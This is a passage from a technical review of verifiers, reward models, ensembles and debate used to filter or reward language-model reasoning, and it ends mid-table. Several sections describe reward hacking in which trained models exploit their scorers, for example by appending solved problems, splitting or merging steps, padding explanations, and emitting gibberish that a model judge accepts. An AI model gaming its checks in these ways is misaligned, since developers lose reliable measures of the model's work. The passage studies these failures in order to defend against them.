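The table compares systems built on the 70-billion-parameter model. "Outcome" and "process" stand for the two kinds of reward model.

| Starting point | Filter in self-training | Selection at test time | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Answer check | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
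| Human solutions | Answer check | Outcome | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | Outcome | Outcome | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | Process | Process | 3.8% | 12.9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Answer check | Outcome | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Outcome | Outcome | 5.5% | 13.8% |

Most of the improvement in reasoning came from selection at test time. With the same training, replacing the majority vote with the outcome reward model cut the share of flawed solutions from 12.1% to 3.7%. The differences among the three systems at 3.4% to 3.8% are too small to mean much.

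The last two rows are a better test of the training filter, because both systems had the same starting point and the same kind of selection at test time. Replacing the answer check with the outcome reward model during training lowered the share from 12.4% to 5.5%. Two people checked each solution, and these figures average the errors that both saw with those that at least one saw. But if we count only the errors that both saw, the shares are 2.1% and 2.6%, so the improvement disappears. The training sets also differed, because the answer check kept every right-answer solution and the reward model kept only one per problem.

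The outcome reward model may have done so well because its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this agreement may be specific to GSM8K, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The two reward models were also closely related, because the researchers had so few step labels that they built the process reward model by training the outcome reward model further.

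A reward model can also be used to discard doubtful answers, though this loses some right ones too. When the best system could skip 30% of the questions, its error rate fell from 12.7% to 2.7%. If the 2.7% counts only the questions it answered, then for every 100 questions it dropped about 11 wrong answers and 19 right ones, which means it accepted 15% of the wrong answers and 78% of the right ones.

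### More labels from fewer people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that step feedback clearly outperformed answer feedback on harder problems. They collected 800,000 step labels for MATH, a set of competition problems, and their best model solved 78% of a representative part of the test set. Later work has relied heavily on these labels, but they cover only about 12,000 problems, and collecting more is expensive.

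Developers can label steps automatically by having a model continue a solution many times from each step. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, a step counts as reliable if many of its continuations reach the right answer. This method still relies on checking the final answer, so a wrong step can get a good label if the model often guesses the answer or recovers from the mistake.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model check each solution 16 times without an answer key, then took a majority vote on every step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

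Giving the checker the right answer also helped, but slightly less than voting did. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, a process reward model trained on labels from single checks scored 63.9. The score was 66.4 when the checker was given the answer and 67.5 when the labels came from votes. The researchers explain the difference by saying that a checker given the answer tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that reach it. A process reward model trained on such labels would miss many of the same errors as an answer check.

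### Rubrics and unjustified leaps

A general step scorer has to infer what a sound solution to each problem requires. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, gave theirs a rubric, or marking scheme, for each problem. They focused particularly on miracle steps, where a solution jumps to a correct result that its reasoning doesn't support. In one example, a solution derives x = −827 from a wrong equation and then continues with x = 73, which is correct.

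The model may remember some of these answers. The researchers asked it to answer each problem without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flawed reasoning. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, each worth ten points and meant to apply to any valid method. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the points that Gemini would give. On a test of finding flawed solutions with right answers, the small model's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model without rubrics. But 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks still had flawed reasoning, so even a filter that required full marks would let many bad solutions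 into a training set.

Mang and colleagues used the rubric score as the reward in online reinforcement learning for a four-billion-parameter model, and compared the trained model with a copy rewarded for right answers. They then used Gemini to classify the flaws in both models' solutions that reached the right answer.

| Kind of flaw | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
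| Missing conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, while errors that don't affect the answer rose by 76%. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for small errors. In their example, the rubric-trained model solves a geometry problem correctly, then gets a coordinate wrong while checking its result. A filter that rejects any solution with a wrong step would discard this one.

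The counts leave out every solution that received full marks from Gemini, because the researchers wanted to study errors that the rubrics could address. The counts are therefore a poor measure of errors that the rubrics miss. Training on rubric scores probably also caused more of the model's flawed solutions to receive full marks and be left out. If so, miracle steps actually fell by less than 71%.

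Gemini was also a strict judge. Measured against human labels, it accepted only 9 of 304 flawed solutions but rejected 93 of 555 sound ones. So nearly a quarter of the solutions it rejected were sound, although the paper calls such false alarms very few. It was about equally strict with both models, so its strictness shouldn't distort the comparison much.

The human labels point to a smaller overall improvement. People found flawed reasoning in 152 of 403 solutions (37.7%) from the model rewarded for answers and in 153 of 457 (33.5%) from the rubric-trained model. This difference could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model may also have solved more of the hard problems, where flawed reasoning is more common, and this would hide some of its improvement.

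There is clearer evidence that the rubrics helped the model find sound solutions. Each model made 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The share of problems for which at least one attempt reached the right answer and also passed Gemini's check rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

### Models that learn to please the step scorer

Online reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to find a scorer's weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, using their process reward model as the scorer in place of an answer key, and described three ways the model exploited the scorer.

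In the most damaging exploit, the model followed its own solution with an unrelated problem that was already solved. The scorer judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

The other two exploits depended on how the reward combined the step scores. In one version, 60% of the reward came from the scorer's final verdict and 40% from the share of steps it marked as correct. A failed solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30. If the model splits the three correct steps into 19 smaller ones, the same failed solution earns 0.38. Models trained this way broke simple operations into more and more steps. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to write its whole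 solution as one step.

Penalties on the number of steps countered both exploits. The researchers also tried ignoring the step scores and basing the reward only on the scorer's final verdict, which it gives after working through the steps. With this reward and the format rules, the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training with an answer key. A more elaborate reward reinforced only the correct steps in successful solutions and discouraged only the wrong steps in failed ones. It did about three points better on three of the benchmarks, but it needed a step penalty to work.

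The model that reached 47.4% was trained with a scorer that explained its judgement of each step. A version that gave judgements without explanations was slightly better at finding errors on ProcessBench, scoring 67.5 against 65.7, but the model trained with it reached only 44.1%. Gupta and Joshi also found, with other verifiers, that the more accurate verifier did not produce the better model.

### Step scores rise while answers stay wrong

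*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) studied a reward based on the product of the step scores, again with GRPO. The step scores rose quickly during training while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. By itself, this is weak evidence of an exploit, because the researchers measured both on problems that the model had failed on every attempt after a first round of training. The share of right answers on these problems stayed near zero with every method they tried.

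A check with a second process reward model is more convincing. Solutions from the model trained on the product averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training, but only 0.03 on the second scorer. With the researchers' own method, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. About 2% of the answers were right with each method, so the model trained on the product had mostly learned to write solutions that one scorer scored highly.

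Wrong solutions with high scores tended to be longer and have more steps than those with low scores. Multiplying the step scores usually penalizes extra steps, but the penalty almost disappears when every step scores close to 1. A model that has learned to write such steps can therefore add many of them with little effect on the solution's score.

The damage varied greatly between experiments. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% on MATH-500 after training on the product, against 39.8% after training on right answers. With a different, weaker process reward model, it scored 36.2%. A seven-billion-parameter model lost less than a point. These appear to be single runs, so we can't say which difference mattered most.

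VeriGate is named for its remedy, a gate that gives the answer check priority. If some of the model's attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, training uses only the answer check. It uses the step scores only when every attempt fails and GRPO would otherwise have no training signal. Agrawal and colleagues also changed how the scores are used, crediting each step with its own score plus those of all later steps and comparing this total with the average for the same problem. A trick that raises every total for a problem by the same amount then earns no reward, but a trick that only some attempts use can still earn one.

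| Training of the smaller model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The gate accounts for most of the recovery, since adding it to the plain product brought accuracy back to the level of training on answers. But when an attempt succeeds, its answer alone still decides the reward, so a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, such as a miracle step, gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

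An acceptance filter can avoid this by requiring both a right answer and a good step score. It would then reject everything the answer check rejects, but it could also reject many good solutions. Agrawal and colleagues found that the product matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions to harder problems received low scores.

### Seven weakened verifiers and an exact score

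All these studies rely on people or other models to judge the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can judge the reasoning exactly. A fixed list of rules decides whether to allow or block a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool and the user's role, with only 124,416 possible combinations. The model must explain a decision by naming the features that caused it.

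A program can try every combination of features, so it can find every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that determines the decision regardless of the others and no longer does so if any feature is removed. The exact score is 2PR / (P + R), with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision (P) is the fraction of the listed features that belong to any such reason, and recall (R) is the fraction of a single reason that the explanation covers. If three features determine the decision and the explanation lists exactly those, it scores 1. If it lists eight features including those three, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

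The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model with online reinforcement learning, using the exact score or one of seven weakened verifiers as the reward. They measured every result with the exact score, on rule lists the model had not seen in training. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from two seeds.

| Verifier used as reward | Its weakness | Exact score after training |
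|---|---|---|
| Exact score | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the named features settle the decision, but not whether all are needed | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 |
| Extraction noise | Misreads whether each feature was named, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30% | 5%: 0.821; 15%: 0.678, 0.648; 30%: 0.641 |
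| Coarse taxonomy | Can't tell related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Relies on a language model to read which features were named | 0.865 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations. Under the sufficiency verifier, the average number of named features rose from between five and six to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other. The explanations were less accurate after training than before, but the verifier's score in the first run was 0.940. The recall-only verifier gave 0.974 when the exact score was 0.692. A developer who had only the verifiers' scores would have seen almost perfect results.

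Heavy noise did about as much damage, but the noisy verifier's score was also low, so the developer would have had some warning. The outcome-only verifier failed because nearly every explanation had the right decision. The rewards within a group were therefore usually equal, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. In self-training, the same check would accept almost every explanation, including padded ones.

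The three remaining verifiers did little harm because they usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Before training, the researchers used a set of prepared explanations to measure each verifier's selection error s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The error was 0.504 (about chance) for the outcome-only verifier, 0.208 for sufficiency, 0.132 for recall only and 0.030 for the coarse taxonomy.

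They then compared each result with that of training on the exact score and found that the loss was roughly βsu, where u is the fraction of training steps with unequal rewards. The factor β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic verifiers therefore did more than twice as much harm for the same amount of misranking. The researchers suggest that the model can exploit an optimistic verifier, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

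The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original runs, the sufficiency verifier caused a loss of 0.218 points compared with the exact score. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different software and varied settings, including a second model. They found a loss every time, but it ranged only from 0.017 to 0.096, and in three cases it was too small to distinguish from noise. Several planned tests failed to explain the difference. The values of β were also much lower, though the optimistic verifiers again did more harm. In a matched pair of these runs, the recall-only verifier caused a loss of 0.122, compared with 0.083 for the other verifier that the model had exploited.

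Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to rewards of this kind, so that unnecessary features lower the score. But even the exact score can hide padding when it combines precision and recall into one number. When the researchers tested their models on real access policies, the one trained on sufficiency still named nearly every feature. Its precision tied for the lowest of all the models, but its recall was so high that it had the best combined score.

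## Several verifiers at once: what agreement catches and what it shares

A model trained against one scorer can learn to write solutions that only that scorer rates highly, as Agrawal and colleagues found with process reward models. A filter that also used a second scorer would probably have rejected most of those solutions. But another verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two verifiers miss the same errors, they accept the same bad solutions, and their agreement is no evidence that the solutions are good.

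### Rules for combining verdicts

The strictest rule accepts a solution only if every verifier accepts it. A majority rule requires more than half of them, and the most lenient rule requires only one. When verifiers give scores instead of verdicts, requiring the lowest score to pass a threshold is the same as requiring every verifier to accept. With an odd number of verifiers, applying the threshold to the median score works like a majority vote.

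The average offers less protection than the median or the lowest score, since one very high score can outweigh several low ones. Suppose a filter requires a score of at least 0.5, and four verifiers give a solution 0.2 while a fifth gives it 2.7. The solution passes on the average, which is 0.7, but fails on the median and the lowest score, which are both 0.2. The filter could also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average, such as half the variance of the scores. The variance here is 1, so the adjusted score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the filter rejects the solution.

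Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of bad solutions and reject 5% of good ones, and a filter keeps only the solutions that both accept. If their errors are independent, the filter keeps 10% × 10% = 1% of bad solutions and 95% × 95% = 90.25% of good ones. It therefore rejects 9.75% of good solutions, almost twice as many as a single verifier.

In practice, a bad solution that looks convincing to one verifier often looks convincing to others too. If both verifiers accept a fraction f of bad solutions, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on those solutions, the pair accepts

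f² + ρf(1 − f)

of them. With f at 10%, this is 3.7% at a correlation of 0.3 and 5.5% at 0.5. The table applies these rates to a hard task on which only 5% of the model's samples are good. In the correlated cases, it assumes the same correlation for good solutions.

| Rule | Bad accepted | Good rejected | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 5% | 66.7% |
| Both accept, independent errors | 1% | 9.75% | 17.4% |
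| Both accept, correlation 0.3 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 43.4% |
| Both accept, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 53.0% |
| Two of three accept, independent errors | 2.8% | 0.7% | 34.9% |
| Either of two accepts, independent errors | 19% | 0.25% | 78.4% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier accepts 55% of the bad solutions that the first one accepted, so more than half of the training set is still bad. If 3% of bad solutions would pass every verifier a developer could add, f cannot fall below 3%, and each new verifier may reject more good solutions.

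### Ensembles of reward models

Much of the early work on combining verifiers used reward models trained on preferences. Such a model learns from pairs of responses in which one is labeled better, and then scores new responses. An ensemble is a group of these models with a rule for combining their scores.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a simulation where a reward model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of responses in place of human raters. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed. They used these models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, which is the selection step of self-training without the fine-tuning.

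The large model's scores served as the measure of true quality. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, where the ensemble's score kept rising while true quality began to fall. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented this.

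In online reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but ending it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and it noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using labels from people. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

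The researchers compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining against ensembles of five that shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. On a summarization task, they used each ensemble to pick the best of several summaries. The chosen summary beat the starting model's normal output 90% of the time with different pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons and may have had some of the same faults, but a separate language model, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' choices. The lowest-score rule did somewhat worse overall than the other rules, but the differences were small.

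Ensemble members shared errors even when their pretraining differed, and online reinforcement learning amplified those errors. An assistant model began writing about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source text. A model rewarded for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so no rule for combining their scores could have prevented them.

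Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the model's outputs far from the data the reward models were trained on. The reward models may all extrapolate to these outputs in the same wrong way, and a penalty for disagreement has no effect when they agree. The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles also shared their pretraining, but they had to approximate another reward model, which may be easier than approximating human judgement.

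Later designs have made ensembles need less compute, often by letting the members share more. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an ensemble whose members share a single language model and differ only in the final layer. It also cites a comparison in which members with their own LoRA weights resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in that layer. This fits the results on pretraining, where members that had less in common made a better ensemble.

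### One verifier in training, three judges outside it

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used several verifiers to measure how far a model exploits one of them. They used online reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric of weighted criteria. A language model, the training verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it credited.

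A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics as the training verifier, so any difference in their verdicts came from the verifiers themselves. The panel had no influence on training, so it served as a held-out test.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject. If the model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. Criteria that only two members reject don't count, which makes the measure conservative. The rate is the share of false positives among new credits, so it doesn't give f.

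The researchers compared a weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The table's first three rows compare each verifier's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority verdict.

| | Medicine, weak | Medicine, strong | Science, weak | Science, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the panel | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited (share of all criteria) | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
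| Wrongly rejected (share of all criteria) | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (seven-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The paper calls the second-row figures false-positive rates, but they are shares of all criteria, including those the answers met. The weak verifier's f was therefore higher, at least 11% in medicine and at least 20% in science.

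With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. By the end, the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credits in medicine. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the medical runs. With the strong verifier, the two scores stayed close and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend.

The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model reached about 0.32 and stayed there. The weak verifier's reward did not reflect the decline and was still near its highest value at the end of training. Each configuration had only one training run, but chance is an unlikely explanation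 because the results were similar in both subjects and at three model sizes.

Running a panel like this at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no verifier. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it gave the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the model learned what the rubrics require. Changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within runs. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking or began to widen midway through training, around when the panel's score peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, though it doesn't identify which solutions to reject.

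### What a stronger verifier still let through

The strong verifier wrongly gave credit in about one-seventh as many cases as the weak one, but its errors were of much the same kinds. The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 cases from all the runs. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the answer implied or left out but never stated. The other 29.4% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that lacked the specific claim.

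The similar mix suggests that the two verifiers share weaknesses, but it doesn't show how strongly their errors correlate. If they fail in the same ways but on different answers, requiring both to accept would still remove many errors. Both verifiers come from OpenAI, so a pair from different companies might share fewer weaknesses.

Although the panel was diverse in this respect, each member gave the same verdict as the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The researchers also compared the verifiers with human experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, which averages how well a verifier identifies passes and failures. On medical answers, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and their unanimous verdict scored 80.5. The results in science were similar. Requiring agreement therefore did not bring the verdicts closer to the experts', as one would expect if the three models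 mostly make the same mistakes. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the experts, who also differ among themselves.

The strong training verifier did just as well on this test, scoring 80.2 in medicine. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been right, so the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% are less certain than the large gap between the weak and strong runs.

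Other problems came from the rubrics. The researchers had the same three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise.

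In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and 8.6% covered factual errors or unwanted content. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, which may be why the same model improved there. All verifiers that apply the same rubric share its gaps, however capable they are. A judge that never sees the rubric is more likely to catch problems the rubric leaves out.

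### Accepting what either verifier accepts

Developers sometimes combine verifiers for the opposite purpose, to save good solutions that a strict check rejects. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They started with the rule-based checker math-verify, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the key has π/4. So they passed every answer it rejected to a small language model, and accepted a solution if either verifier approved it.

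The table gives results for DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The error figures come from a fixed sample of solutions labeled by GPT-4o, whose labels closely matched those of human checkers. The last column is the average score on six benchmarks after online reinforcement learning with GRPO, using the best checkpoint of each run. A solution counts as good here if its final answer is right, whatever its reasoning.

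| Filter | Good rejected | False-positive share | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 6.5% | 0.5% | 55.0% |
| Rules or untrained judge | 3.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |
| Rules or fine-tuned judge | 2.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |

Adding the untrained judge halved the false rejections and improved the trained model by 2.3 points. The false-positive share almost tripled but remained low. The tradeoff was worse on Skywork-OR1, a harder set, where false rejections fell only from 12.3% to 9.7% and the false-positive share rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. Huang and colleagues describe the combined filter's precision as above 98%, but the 4.6% false-positive share implies a precision of 95.4% on Skywork-OR1.

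They then fine-tuned the judge on labelled verdicts. Of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62%, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 iterations of reinforcement learning, the model began to answer with a single meaningless symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, and the judge accepted these answers. The training reward surged while the reward according to GPT-4o collapsed.

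The rules had rejected every one of these answers, but the combined filter accepted them because the judge did. The two verifiers made very different errors, which would have helped if both had to accept an answer. When either can accept, the filter has the loopholes of both. But requiring both would have brought back all the false rejections the judge was there to prevent. A separate check that the response contains a readable answer would probably have stopped these exploits with little downside.

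The same fine-tuned judge also lowered scores on other data. After training on Skywork-OR1, the model scored 55.5% with the judge and 58.7% with the rules alone. On a set of general science questions, the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, so a second verifier could recover more of them. Adding a different model judge raised the trained model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 41.4% to 45.0%. With the fine-tuned judge, the score fell to 35.9%, slightly below the score before training.

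Fixed samples from an ordinary model contain few gibberish answers, so testing a judge on them reveals little about how it handles gibberish. Huang and colleagues therefore paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of adversarial answers. The untrained judge accepted 20.8% of the gibberish answers and the fine-tuned judge 10.6%, yet the model exploited the fine-tuned judge with gibberish, not the untrained one. An attack test can therefore reveal a loophole without showing whether a model will find it. The researchers suspect that a stronger model would also have found the untrained judge's weaknesses.

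xVerify-3B, a judge that gives a verdict without writing reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the adversarial answers in six representative categories. When it replaced the other judges in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives adversarial answers more opportunity to influence the verdict. But xVerify-3B was also trained differently from the fine-tuned judge and has twice as many parameters, and the researchers report only one training run with it.

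In a single round of self-training, the model can't adapt to the judge, so the fine-tuned judge would have been a reasonable choice for DeepScaleR.

### A critic instead of another vote

Another way to reduce shared errors is to give the judge an argument against the solution. In debate, a method for supervising AI systems, models argue for opposing positions and a judge decides between them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a version of debate in online reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics problems.

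One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote solutions and, under a different prompt, critiques of them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the problem, the solution and the critique, and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The solution's reward was the share of verdicts that judged its answer right, and the critique's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

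When the judge worked without critiques, its verdicts became less reliable as training went on, and the model's accuracy fell after an early peak while the reward kept rising. With critiques, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without critiques and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The model exploited an even weaker judge faster, but letting it reply to each critique offset this.

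Part of the stability may come from slower training. In the runs with critiques, the learning rate was a quarter as high and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions, so it had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. A filter with such a critic would reject nearly all good solutions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful argument. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with a single number that combines both kinds of error, which doesn't show how many correct solutions the judge rejected because of the critiques.

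The critic has the same weights as the model that wrote the solution and differs only in its incentive, so it doesn't add diversity in the usual sense. It can point out mistakes that the model is able to recognize, but not those the model would miss in either role. The judge also rules only on the final answer, not on the reasoning.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the labels directly by comparing debate with judging an answer alone, and concludes that debate helps weak judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found less benefit for model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In their experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology, without any training. Debate improved accuracy for some model judges and lowered it for others.

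They also tried panels of three to seven judges. With weighted voting, human panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly, even with larger panels. When similar models discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In panels of different models, they corrected wrong answers more often. A filter with several similar judges should therefore collect their verdicts separately, because discussion can spread one judge's mistake to the others.

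## Two equal patches, different outcomes: whether errors move to what the filter still accepts

Even a stricter filter accepts some bad solutions. Once it rejects one kind of error, another kind that still passes may become more common. This is called migration, and it can happen in three ways. Removing other errors can give the surviving one a larger share of the accepted solutions, even though the model writes it no more often than before. Training can amplify the surviving error, so that the model writes it more often relative to correct solutions. The model can also discover a new exploit that was absent from its earlier samples. Only amplification and discovery involve learning, but a developer who looks only at the accepted solutions may see the same increase in all three cases.

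### A larger share with nothing learned

In this example, a model writes 1,000 solutions. Of these, 400 are correct, 60 pass by exploit A, 20 pass by exploit B, and the filter rejects the other 520. The developer then tightens the filter to block exploit A.

| Accepted solutions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 400 |
| Exploit A | 60 | 0 |
| Exploit B | 20 | 20 |
| Share of B | 4.2% | 4.8% |
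| False-positive share | 16.7% | 4.8% |

B's share rises although the model has not changed. The tighter filter is still much better because it cuts the false-positive share by more than two-thirds.

On tasks the model cannot solve, the shift is far larger. If the model writes 60 solutions with A, 20 with B and none that are right, B makes up a quarter of the accepted solutions before the change and all of them afterwards. These tasks now add fewer examples to the training set, but each one trains the model towards B. A developer can tell such a shift from real growth in B by measuring B's share of all samples, including the rejected ones, which stays at 2% here.

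### What ideal filtering preserves

Suppose training then worked perfectly, and the model wrote exactly the mixture that the tighter filter accepted. Right solutions would rise from 40% to 95.2% of its samples, and B would rise from 2% to 4.8%. Both grow by the same factor, so there are still 20 right solutions for every one that uses B. As in the earlier example with hidden tests, more rounds with the same filter would change nothing. The important measure after training is therefore the ratio of B to right solutions on the same task.

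Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this result as a baseline for online reinforcement learning. They consider training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal outcome, the probability of each solution is proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted solution has a reward of 1, so the exponential multiplies all of them by the same number and their proportions stay as they were.

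B's share of accepted solutions across several tasks can still change when the ratio of B to right solutions stays the same on each task. For example, suppose 40% of samples are right and 2% use B on an easy task, while 1% are right and 2% use B on a hard one. With 1,000 samples from each, the filter accepts 450 solutions, and 40 of them (8.9%) use B. After ideal training, every sample passes on both tasks. B then makes up 4.8% of the samples on the easy task and 66.7% on the hard one, or 35.7% overall, because the hard task now supplies as many accepted solutions as the easy one. Li and colleagues calculated that this effect alone would raise the pooled false-positive share in their experiment by 5.7 points, so they calculated the share for each problem separately and averaged the results.

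### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Real training departs from the baseline because a model uses the same weights for every task. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one task can also make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues studied this with a 101,706-parameter model that answers 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with a two-digit string. Because the model is small and only 100 strings are possible, they could compute the exact probability of every answer at every training step instead of estimating it from samples.

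For each problem, their verifier accepts the correct product and one chosen wrong answer. For 7 × 8, it might accept 97 as well as 56. The researchers kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one. In one version each problem had its own wrong answer, and in another the verifier accepted the same wrong string for all 64 problems.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, random answers and accepted wrong answers (false positives). The model then answered correctly 44.1% of the time, and false positives made up 12.8% of its accepted answers on the average problem. Next, the researchers ran 400 steps of online reinforcement learning with each of ten seeds.

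| | A different wrong answer for each problem | One wrong answer for all problems |
|---|---|---|
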